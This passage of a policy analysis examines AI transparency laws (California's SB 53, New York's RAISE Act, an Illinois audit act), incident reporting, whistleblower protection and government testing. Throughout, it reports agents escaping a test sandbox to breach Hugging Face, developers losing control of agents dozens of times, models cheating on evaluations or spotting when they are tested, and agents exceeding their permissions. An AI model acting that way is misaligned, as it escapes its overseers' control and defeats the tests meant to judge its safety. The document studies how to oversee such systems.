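A duty to report near misses needs a definition of "near miss", and experts have not agreed on one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines it as an event that could have caused harm but did not. That definition works for research but would be too broad for a compulsory duty, because nearly any misbehaviour by a capable agent could have caused harm in other circumstances. For example, METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests.

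A hypothetical developer might run a million agent tasks a day. If an agent tried to exceed its permissions in one task out of every 10,000, the company would have 100 possible near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. A state office could not investigate them all, and the serious ones would be hard to find. If one attempt in a thousand got past a control, a duty to report only successful attempts would produce about 37 reports a year, which a small office could read.

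The federal guidance draws roughly this line. It defines an incident as an agent compromising its operator's controls, and a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. Developers will still disagree about what was foreseeable, but they can more easily judge whether an agent got past a control than whether an event increased the risk of a catastrophe, as they must do under SB 53.

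Arnold and Llerena would accept more reports but make each one easier to file. They suggest that developers report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. A company could send a simple notice while it dealt with a serious incident, provide the details afterwards, and cover less urgent events in periodic reports. They also want regulators to have the power to change the list of what must be reported, since a type of failure becomes less informative once everyone understands it. Dixon and Frase (2024) earlier drew lessons for AI from reporting systems in other fields in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*.

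More reporting could, however, discourage developers from monitoring their agents, because a developer that monitors closely will find more near misses, look worse and do more paperwork than one that doesn't. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and that the state should make reporting cheaper. They also warn that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing incidents. According to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters, OpenAI has said that AI companies have no established standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. The framework may help, but the company can change it and its rivals do not have to follow it. A legal duty to keep logs and monitor agents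 would address the incentive against monitoring more directly, since a developer could no longer avoid reports by not looking.

### Legal exposure and safe harbours

Hoefer identifies a conflict in any reporting system, because the most useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a prosecutor or plaintiff would want the same information. OpenAI faces this risk. California sued it over the Hugging Face breach in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company's lawyers might respond by making its next report as short as the law allows.

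Existing rules give companies that report incidents only limited protection. SB 53's confidentiality rules do not stop the Attorney General from using a report. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the company can still be penalised. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, goes further and proposes safe harbours that would shield companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

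A company could use a safe harbour to escape responsibility for the incident itself. If OpenAI had gained immunity by reporting the July breach, Hugging Face might have been unable to recover its losses. A narrower rule could protect what a company wrote in its report but leave it liable for what its agents did. Investigators and victims could still rely on logs and other evidence, and the company could lose the protection if it reported late or left out important facts. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours is sensible because nobody yet knows how much more candid they would make companies.

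### What aviation reporting can teach

Aviation is the usual model for learning from near misses. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, aviation's safety record is largely due to the industry's practice of studying accidents and incidents. That is plausible, but regulators also certify aircraft, license pilots and order repairs. Reports helped because someone had the power to act on them, which supports GovAI's recommendation that officials check whether companies have fixed the problem.

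Two features of aviation's reporting system would be worth copying. One is that the body that receives reports is separate from the body that punishes. NASA collects the confidential reports, so people do not have to confess directly to their regulator. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and may pass them to other government bodies. The federal guidance is closer to the aviation model because companies can share near misses with NIST, which sets standards and does not regulate AI developers. But they can also share them with the NSA and CISA, and Michael's planned channel would be run from the Department of War.

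The other is independent investigation that covers tests. Küsters points out that aviation investigators examine test flights as well as ordinary ones. Developers often test their most capable models before release and with fewer safeguards, so an investigator limited to released products would have missed much of what happened in July.

Near misses are harder to define in AI than in aviation. Investigators can measure how close two aircraft came to each other, but there is no agreed measure of how close an AI agent came to causing a catastrophe. Reports are also harder to anonymize because there are so few developers. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face had both published accounts of the July breach, for example, removing OpenAI's name from an official summary would have hidden little.

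## What have the disclosure rules produced so far?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In its first eleven months, developers published frameworks and reports, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under two older laws. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public. New York's and Illinois's acts do not take effect until January 2027, so the American record so far comes only from California.

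### What developers have published

SB 53 probably changed the legal status of large developers' documents more than their content. Twelve companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025, when no American law required it. OpenAI had written its Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy, and SB 53 made its promises enforceable in January. When OpenAI released a coding model in February, it published the risk assessment in a system card, as it had for years.

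Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents lets a company make more ambitious commitments in the voluntary one than in the one the state can enforce, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both. Some readers also struggled to copy or download the new framework from Anthropic's website, which makes it harder to compare with other developers' frameworks.

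Nobody can say exactly how many developers have complied, because California does not make them register.

A second Californian disclosure law, AB 2013, also took effect in January and requires developers to publish information about their training data, but some companies have posted documents that reveal little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published something, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), but OpenAI's document was short and general. One sentence says only that the company also uses synthetic data (data generated by a computer). Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that disclosure would give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods.

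SB 53 also leaves the level of detail to developers, so the same thing could happen with safety frameworks.

### How specific are the frameworks?

The most detailed grading of safety frameworks appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with quotations and reasons. They took the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and from newer practices in AI.

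Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry may naturally score low against the standards of nuclear power, so they also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, equally weighted, and one company scored 80 and 10 percent while another scored 20 and 60. Their overall scores would be 45 and 40, but the ceiling would be 70, the average of 80 and 60. For the real frameworks, the ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median score. Companies could therefore improve a great deal just by copying promises their competitors had already made.

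| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though appointing a risk officer requires no new science. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best scores are low, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

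Much of the vagueness concerns the decisions that matter most. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development, and they often didn't make clear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Several companies measured their risks against their competitors', so if one relaxed its standards, the others could follow without breaking any promise.

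Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. SB 53 directly addresses this by requiring developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. If the law is improving the frameworks, the improvement should be easiest to see here.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing. A company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly even with an excellent safety team if that team writes little down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that they mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved subjective judgement.

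The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that supplied the 2024 figures in the California expert report, scores developers on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. In its December 2025 edition, the average score of 13 developers was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the indicators and in the companies covered. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score reflects openness about its models, not their safety. SB 53 doesn't require much of the information that the index counts, so a developer could comply fully and still score poorly.

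The AI Safety Index, from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to grading how companies manage risk in practice. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe used 33 indicators in six areas and covered much more than published frameworks. A panel of experts graded the evidence, and no company received better than a C+ in 2025. The panel had to rely heavily on public documents and on what companies chose to tell it, so a secretive company with good practices would probably receive a lower grade than it deserved. None of the three gradings measures how likely a company's models are to cause a catastrophe.

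### Has SB 53 changed anything?

All three gradings date from before SB 53 took effect, so they can serve as a baseline but cannot show what the law achieved. Repeating them would help, but a higher score in 2026 would not prove that SB 53 caused it. Nearly every leading developer has users in California, so there is no comparison group of similar companies exempt from the law. Smaller developers are a poor substitute because they train less capable models and have fewer staff to write disclosures.

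The EU's code of practice came out at almost the same time as California's law and calls for more detail. A company that improved its framework in 2026 might have been responding to either one, or to the bad publicity after the July breach.

Companies were also already changing their voluntary practices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies made and disclosed those decisions without SB 53.

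A researcher could partly test whether SB 53 improved developers' frameworks by comparing different parts of the same framework. SB 53 requires developers to address internal use, but it does not require them to appoint a risk officer or define how much risk they will tolerate. If frameworks improved on internal use and stayed the same on the other two, the law would be a plausible cause. If they improved equally on everything, a general change in the industry would be a more likely cause. The European code also covers internal use, which complicates this test too, but the test would still be better than comparing total scores.

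The state's first annual incident summary is not due until January 2027. A low number would be hard to interpret because it could mean that few serious incidents happened, that the statutory definition excluded others, or that developers failed to notice or report them.

The tests behind transparency reports are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer could therefore summarise its test results honestly and still mislead readers about the danger.

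### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning that OpenAI thought it could facilitate significant cyber harm.

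OpenAI's framework required models with high cybersecurity risk to have safeguards against the models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released one such model without these safeguards. If the allegation is true, OpenAI violated its own framework, which is unlawful under SB 53.

OpenAI denied violating California's AI safety law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the safeguards in its framework were needed only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published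 with the model.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that even if the documents were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. It also doubted OpenAI's claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international tests of how well models complete tasks on their own.

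One weakness in OpenAI's position on autonomy is that the company decided whether its promise applied using evidence outsiders could not easily check. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, though that may have been the best method available.

Going by the wording, OpenAI would have had a much stronger position if it had changed the framework first, as SB 53 allows. It could then have released the same model with the same safeguards, and the Midas Project would have had little legal basis for complaint. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

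The episode is still some evidence that publication helps outsiders check whether developers keep their promises. Within days, a small organisation with no inside access to OpenAI compared the company's public promise with its public report and raised a specific legal question, whereas before 2026 it could only have accused the company of hypocrisy.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding seems to have followed in the ten months since, so developers still don't know whether a company can rely on a favourable reading of its own ambiguous framework. Stelling and colleagues had noted before the law took effect that it was unclear what would count as a violation.

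### California sues under older laws

The Hugging Face breach led to much stronger action. On 4 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to OpenAI as part of a group of states, criticising the company for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), 15 states joined the demand for transparency. The states made the demand by letter after the breach, and most had no frontier AI law to invoke.

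California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law lets public authorities ask a court to end a danger to the community.

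The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to have strong monitoring and secure sandboxes while failing to follow its internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

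Some of these allegations resemble violations of SB 53's rules on misleading statements and on following a framework. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they allow him to seek more than SB 53's modest fines. The suit asks the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. He also does not have to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident, and state officials had already said it was not one. An "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law can include a violation of another statute, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

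OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. For transparency, the most important detail is that the complaint presents this as a recent admission, made while the office was investigating the company. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri replied that OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to share information.

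OpenAI may have reported some of the 80 incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. But the Attorney General complained that he could not get a full account of them, which suggests that the state had not received one under SB 53. It is more likely that most of the incidents fell outside the law's definition. If so, OpenAI could have complied with SB 53's reporting rules and still left the state largely uninformed about how often it lost control of its agents.

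### A private lawsuit and a call for a stronger law

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, brought a broader case that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies are developing systems they know they cannot reliably control. It cites news reports for four examples of AI agents acting without human control, including one that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and one that bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

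The groups also quote a filing Anthropic made with the federal securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Securities law, which punishes companies for hiding serious risks from investors, produced a blunter warning here than anything SB 53 specifically requires. But such a general warning does not help anyone judge whether a particular model is safe.

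OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before calling for a stronger version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August, it said that legislators should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request makes it harder for other developers to argue that SB 53 already requires too much. OpenAI also risked little by making it, since any amendment would come too late to affect its liability for the breach.

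### Putting SB 53 into practice

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53. Ziosi and her co-authors call the law "a critical first step" and expect it to produce evidence for later policies. They also list basic choices that California still had to make more than a year after Newsom signed the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. These open questions help to explain why developers' documents vary so much.

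According to the guide, California next needs to build up the organisations that can evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The need for better information about incidents was already clear after the Hugging Face breach.

The guide may have more influence than most think-tank reports because Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports. Cuéllar moved to Anthropic and a member of the advisory group moved to OpenAI, which is relevant when judging the guide's favourable view of a law that relies on companies to design their own safety practices.

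Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. That description is generous, because although the Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation, no official has a duty to check a framework or a transparency report against what happened inside the company. ARI, an advocacy group, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That prediction has held up well. A watchdog found the alleged breach in February by reading public documents, and the state began investigating OpenAI's tests only after Hugging Face had caught the intruders itself.

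## Is disclosure enough without outside checks?

A published safety framework can prevent an accident only if people read it and make the developer behave differently. Supporters of disclosure expect this because the state can enforce the promises, outsiders can spot mistakes, and customers, investors and rivals can pressure careless companies. SB 53's first year offers some evidence about enforcement and outside scrutiny but very little about market pressure.

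### How disclosure is supposed to work

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to write companies' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. Enforcement works only if a company makes a specific promise, someone learns that the company broke it, and the Attorney General is willing to sue. Learning about the breach is the hardest step, because the evidence is usually inside the company and the Attorney General needs a reason to investigate.

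Outsiders can find errors only in what a company publishes. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could not test the model's autonomy, which was the point in dispute. Disclosure therefore helps outsiders catch contradictions between a company's documents more than it helps them catch careless testing.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given outsiders more information than the enacted law does. Developers would have had to state how much access outside evaluators had before a release, and what limits the company had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public. A developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have had to explain why. The enacted law requires developers to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

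Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* traces the long history of market pressure as a theory of regulation through securities, environmental and consumer law. The theory holds that once the facts are public, investors and customers leave bad companies, shareholders demand reform, and firms protect their reputations. It fits frontier AI poorly because most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. A business that buys a coding model benefits from its skill but bears almost none of the risk that it will help someone make a weapon. Investors have more to lose, but they can't lose more than they invested, so they too would bear only part of a very large loss. Rivals might copy a company's better safeguards, but they might also see how little it promises and promise less themselves.

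The Stanford article doubts that disclosure will be enough, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not stopped ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples are a good reason not to rely on disclosure to prevent a disaster, although things might have been worse without it.

### A standard that the developer sets

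Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 on ten principles of AI oversight. It finds the law's coverage absent on two, vague on five and partial on three. Even transparency gets only a partial rating, in part because the law doesn't test whether readers understand what developers publish. Some of the low ratings are for data quality and intellectual property, which legislators never meant SB 53 to regulate. The "vague" ratings for safety and accountability matter more. SB 53 received them because it neither bans dangerous releases nor requires independent audits.

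Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but objects that a large company could comply while saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. According to the group, Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the main argument for starting with transparency when his company backed SB 53. In KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said he had worried that SB 1047's "precise tests" would be too rigid for a fast-moving field and would soon be outdated. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker argument against SB 1047, whose final text let developers choose their own tests. It also does not rule out a general minimum, because a law can require reasonable safeguards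 and leave the details to an agency that can revise them.

If the law sets no minimum for what a framework must promise, a weak framework is easier to obey than a strong one. Suppose one company promises ten safety tests before each release and runs nine, while another promises two and runs both. Only the first company has broken SB 53, although it ran more than four times as many tests. The Attorney General could decide not to sue over one missed test, but a cautious lawyer would still advise the company to promise less next time. Public criticism encourages stronger promises, and companies that want a reputation for safety may accept the extra legal risk, but the least careful companies feel the least pressure to do so.

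### Lawsuits, attackers and dangerous releases

Companies also have a legal reason to write less. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois act, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A frank risk assessment could be used in the same ways. SB 53 protects a company from the charge of misleading people if its statements were reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not stop a plaintiff in another case from quoting an admission.

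Concealment is risky too. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled the public about its monitoring. A record of careful assessment, by contrast, could help a developer show that it acted responsibly. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June, Khan (2026) argues that legislators need to decide whether compliance protects a company from liability or only counts as evidence of due care. Treating compliance as evidence seems better because it would reward careful companies without giving them immunity.

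Publication can also help attackers, since a detailed description of a safeguard may show how to get around it. SB 53 allows redactions for this reason, but Khan observes that the permitted categories, such as security, trade secrets and proprietary information, are broad enough to cover almost anything. The commentary proposes that companies file a confidential full version with a regulator and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions. The EU already receives largely unredacted documents, so companies can keep details from attackers by limiting who reads them, without leaving them out of the documents.

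Disclosure alone does not provide a good way to deal with a dangerous model after its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 does not itself require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model people are already using. The company would have to act only if its own framework said so. Other laws can fill part of the gap, as California showed when it asked a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. But the state sued four months after the Hugging Face breach became public, and a court order issued months after a mass-casualty attack could not undo the harm.

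### How audits disappeared and came back

Audits address the hardest step in enforcement, which is finding out whether a company has kept its promises. SB 1047 would have required them, and an Assembly committee added them to SB 53 in July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that auditors would have checked each year whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. California legislators removed it that September to satisfy opponents, and New York legislators also dropped outside evaluation from the RAISE Act under industry pressure.

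Illinois legislators kept audits in their AI bill by changing the details. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by local radio station Rewind 93.5, describes amendments that clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. The amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, an organisation called Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. Legislators also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and stated that the bill did not let private citizens sue.

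The Illinois General Assembly's text gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though a company may make them read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The lead auditor must sign a report that explains any material breach, assesses the company's internal controls and describes how the auditor reached its conclusions. Levi and colleagues explain that a company that fails to have an audit can face the act's civil penalties.

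These audits have three important limits:

- They test whether a company complied with the law and its own framework, so a company that promised very little could pass.
- They cover the section of the act on frameworks, public reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every one.
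- The company sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, and it may keep its redactions even when officials ask for access.

### Cost, competence and independence

The Illinois law requires audits only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the cost of an audit is a weak objection to it. But Khan warns that audits and compulsory tests can act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up approaching the frontier, depending on where legislators set the threshold and who pays. For an established developer, the legal risk from an unfavourable report may matter more than the auditor's fee.

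Competence is a harder problem because there is not yet a large pool of qualified auditors or a common standard for their work. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence" and access to people with expertise in frontier safety, but it does not license auditors. A 2025 California bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, would have required auditors to enrol with the state, give it details of their methods and follow industry best practices. The shortage is a reason to give auditors time to prepare, but waiting for a mature profession could delay audits indefinitely, since few firms will train staff for a service that nobody has to buy. Illinois's start date, about 18 months after the governor signed the act, gives firms a reason to begin that training.

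An auditor that the developer hires and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids the two companies from having a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so a firm that audited all of them would lose about a fifth of its clients in this market if it displeased one.

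Khan suggests rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer select them, and asks why government staff could not do the work. Private assessors are useful when there are too many companies for officials to assess, which is not yet the case with frontier AI. Officials would have no clients to lose and could more easily use classified information, though the government would struggle to match the salaries developers pay. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act. It could amend the law to choose the auditors itself and recover their fees in the same way, which would remove much of the conflict of interest without a new team of government experts.

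### Whom whistleblower law protects

Employees may know about problems that an annual audit misses, such as a manager ignoring a failed test. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects whistleblowers under two laws. An older labour law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or to a responsible person inside the company, and violations of SB 53 now count. SB 53 itself adds protection for a smaller group, "covered employees", when they warn of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

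| Person | Reports a violation of SB 53 | Warns of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Generally not protected | Not protected |
| Outside evaluation company | Not protected | Not protected |

San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* overstates the law's limits when it says the law protects only staff in critical safety roles. The law would also protect an engineer in any department who reported that the company had lied about its safety tests or failed to report an incident. But the newspaper is right that protection for other warnings is narrow. It found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees,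 and cover warnings about safety hazards before anyone is hurt.

Nobody yet knows exactly who counts as a covered employee. A court could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. The danger must also be very large. A risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, nor does a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, overstated the problem when she said an employee would need "a crystal ball". But it is difficult to estimate how many people a new model might harm, and someone who could lose a job over the answer may keep quiet.

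SB 53's most serious omission is protection for outside evaluators. The July 2025 version of the bill would have stopped developers from using contracts to silence companies that helped them assess catastrophic risk, but legislators removed this protection. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, warn that a developer can use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from alerting a regulator, or even the developer's own board. A company could then truthfully report that outsiders had tested its model while preventing them from revealing their concerns.

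Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower wording. He said that if too many people had protection, some might use it unfairly, and that AI companies had legitimate concerns about trade secrets. But SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, not leaks to newspapers. An evaluator's confidential report to the Attorney General would put trade secrets at no greater risk than an employee's.

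New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that law also protects contractors and applies to a significant danger to even one person. Someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law may therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

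California's maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000 per violation, is trivial for a large developer. Employees can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished them anyway. SB 53 does not address the threat that William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, described to the US Senate in 2024. He said departing staff would lose all their shares in the company if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

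Legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't ensure that anyone acts on their warnings. Companies must give whistleblowers monthly updates and tell their directors about reports every quarter, but the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. In a survey of frontier AI staff by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people replied, and Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey, so the result may not represent the whole industry. It still suggests that California needs technical staff who can assess reports, as well as a hotline.

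### Compulsory testing before release

By 2026, some developers were proposing that the government test models directly. OpenAI's June blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not stop a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

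Khan considers this the weakest part of the plan, because the rule would bind developers least when evaluators were busiest. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, but recruiting scarce specialists is the harder problem. A missed deadline could instead trigger a short extension, which would give evaluators more time without letting them delay a release indefinitely.

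Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration. The government could block or reverse a release that failed the tests. The proposal went far beyond the transparency law that Amodei had praised the year before. He had thought precise tests too rigid for SB 1047, but his company now wanted government testing.

In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for three layers of checks: developers' own evaluations, independent assessments by qualified third parties, and government tests for the most consequential risks. At the "true frontier", the government tests would be compulsory before release. Microsoft also wants legislators to create powers in advance, starting with the power to demand information and extending, if necessary, to limiting access to computing power. Constantin (2026) reports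 in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that the plan would let officials halt frontier releases by mid-2027.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said on 8 December that voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). SB 53's requirements are compulsory, so his remark is not direct evidence that such laws have failed. But no state law, including SB 53, requires the safety testing Microsoft is asking for.

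Government testing would address the main weakness of disclosure by letting someone other than the developer decide that a model is too dangerous to release. Officials also have classified knowledge of weapons that companies lack. But there are no agreed tests for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a pass could create false confidence. Khan adds that if developers write the benchmarks, even a neutral law would become "an industry regime". Microsoft wants industry expertise involved from the start but says governments should keep authority over the requirements.

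A check at release would also come too late for accidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. Preventing a similar breach would require rules for how companies build and test models, such as one requiring the "safety brake" Microsoft has proposed, an external control that could pause or shut down a system acting without authorisation.

### Does transparency prepare for stronger rules or delay them?

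An auditor needs a written framework to check, and a government tester needs to know which risks a developer has already examined. Khan calls transparency the most "build-ready" part of OpenAI's plan because the companies' documents and the legal templates already exist. Illinois quickly built on them, enacting an audit requirement nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, with much of the same text as that law. OpenAI's blueprint describes the three state laws as a foundation for federal legislation and "not its endpoint".

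A disclosure law in one state can also weaken a stronger bill in another, as happened in New York. The RAISE Act as first passed required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. After California enacted SB 53, OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, lobbied Governor Hochul to match it. San Francisco Public Press, citing City & State New York, reports that she proposed replacing the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. The bill's sponsors kept some stronger provisions in December, but the amended act is mainly a disclosure law like California's.

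Congress could lock in SB 53's limitations nationwide if it copied the law and overrode the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that updating a federal statute can take years even when legislators agree on the need. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules require equally strict audits, but Congress could override that condition too.

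Disclosure therefore helps prepare for stronger rules when legislators treat it as a minimum, but delays them when companies can use it as a reason to go no further. OpenAI's blueprint could do either, because it would add federal tests but also override state laws on frontier safety. Congress could write the pre-emption clause quickly, while CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests. Keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests were working would prevent a gap in which developers had to satisfy neither.

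## What can the UK require of AI developers today?

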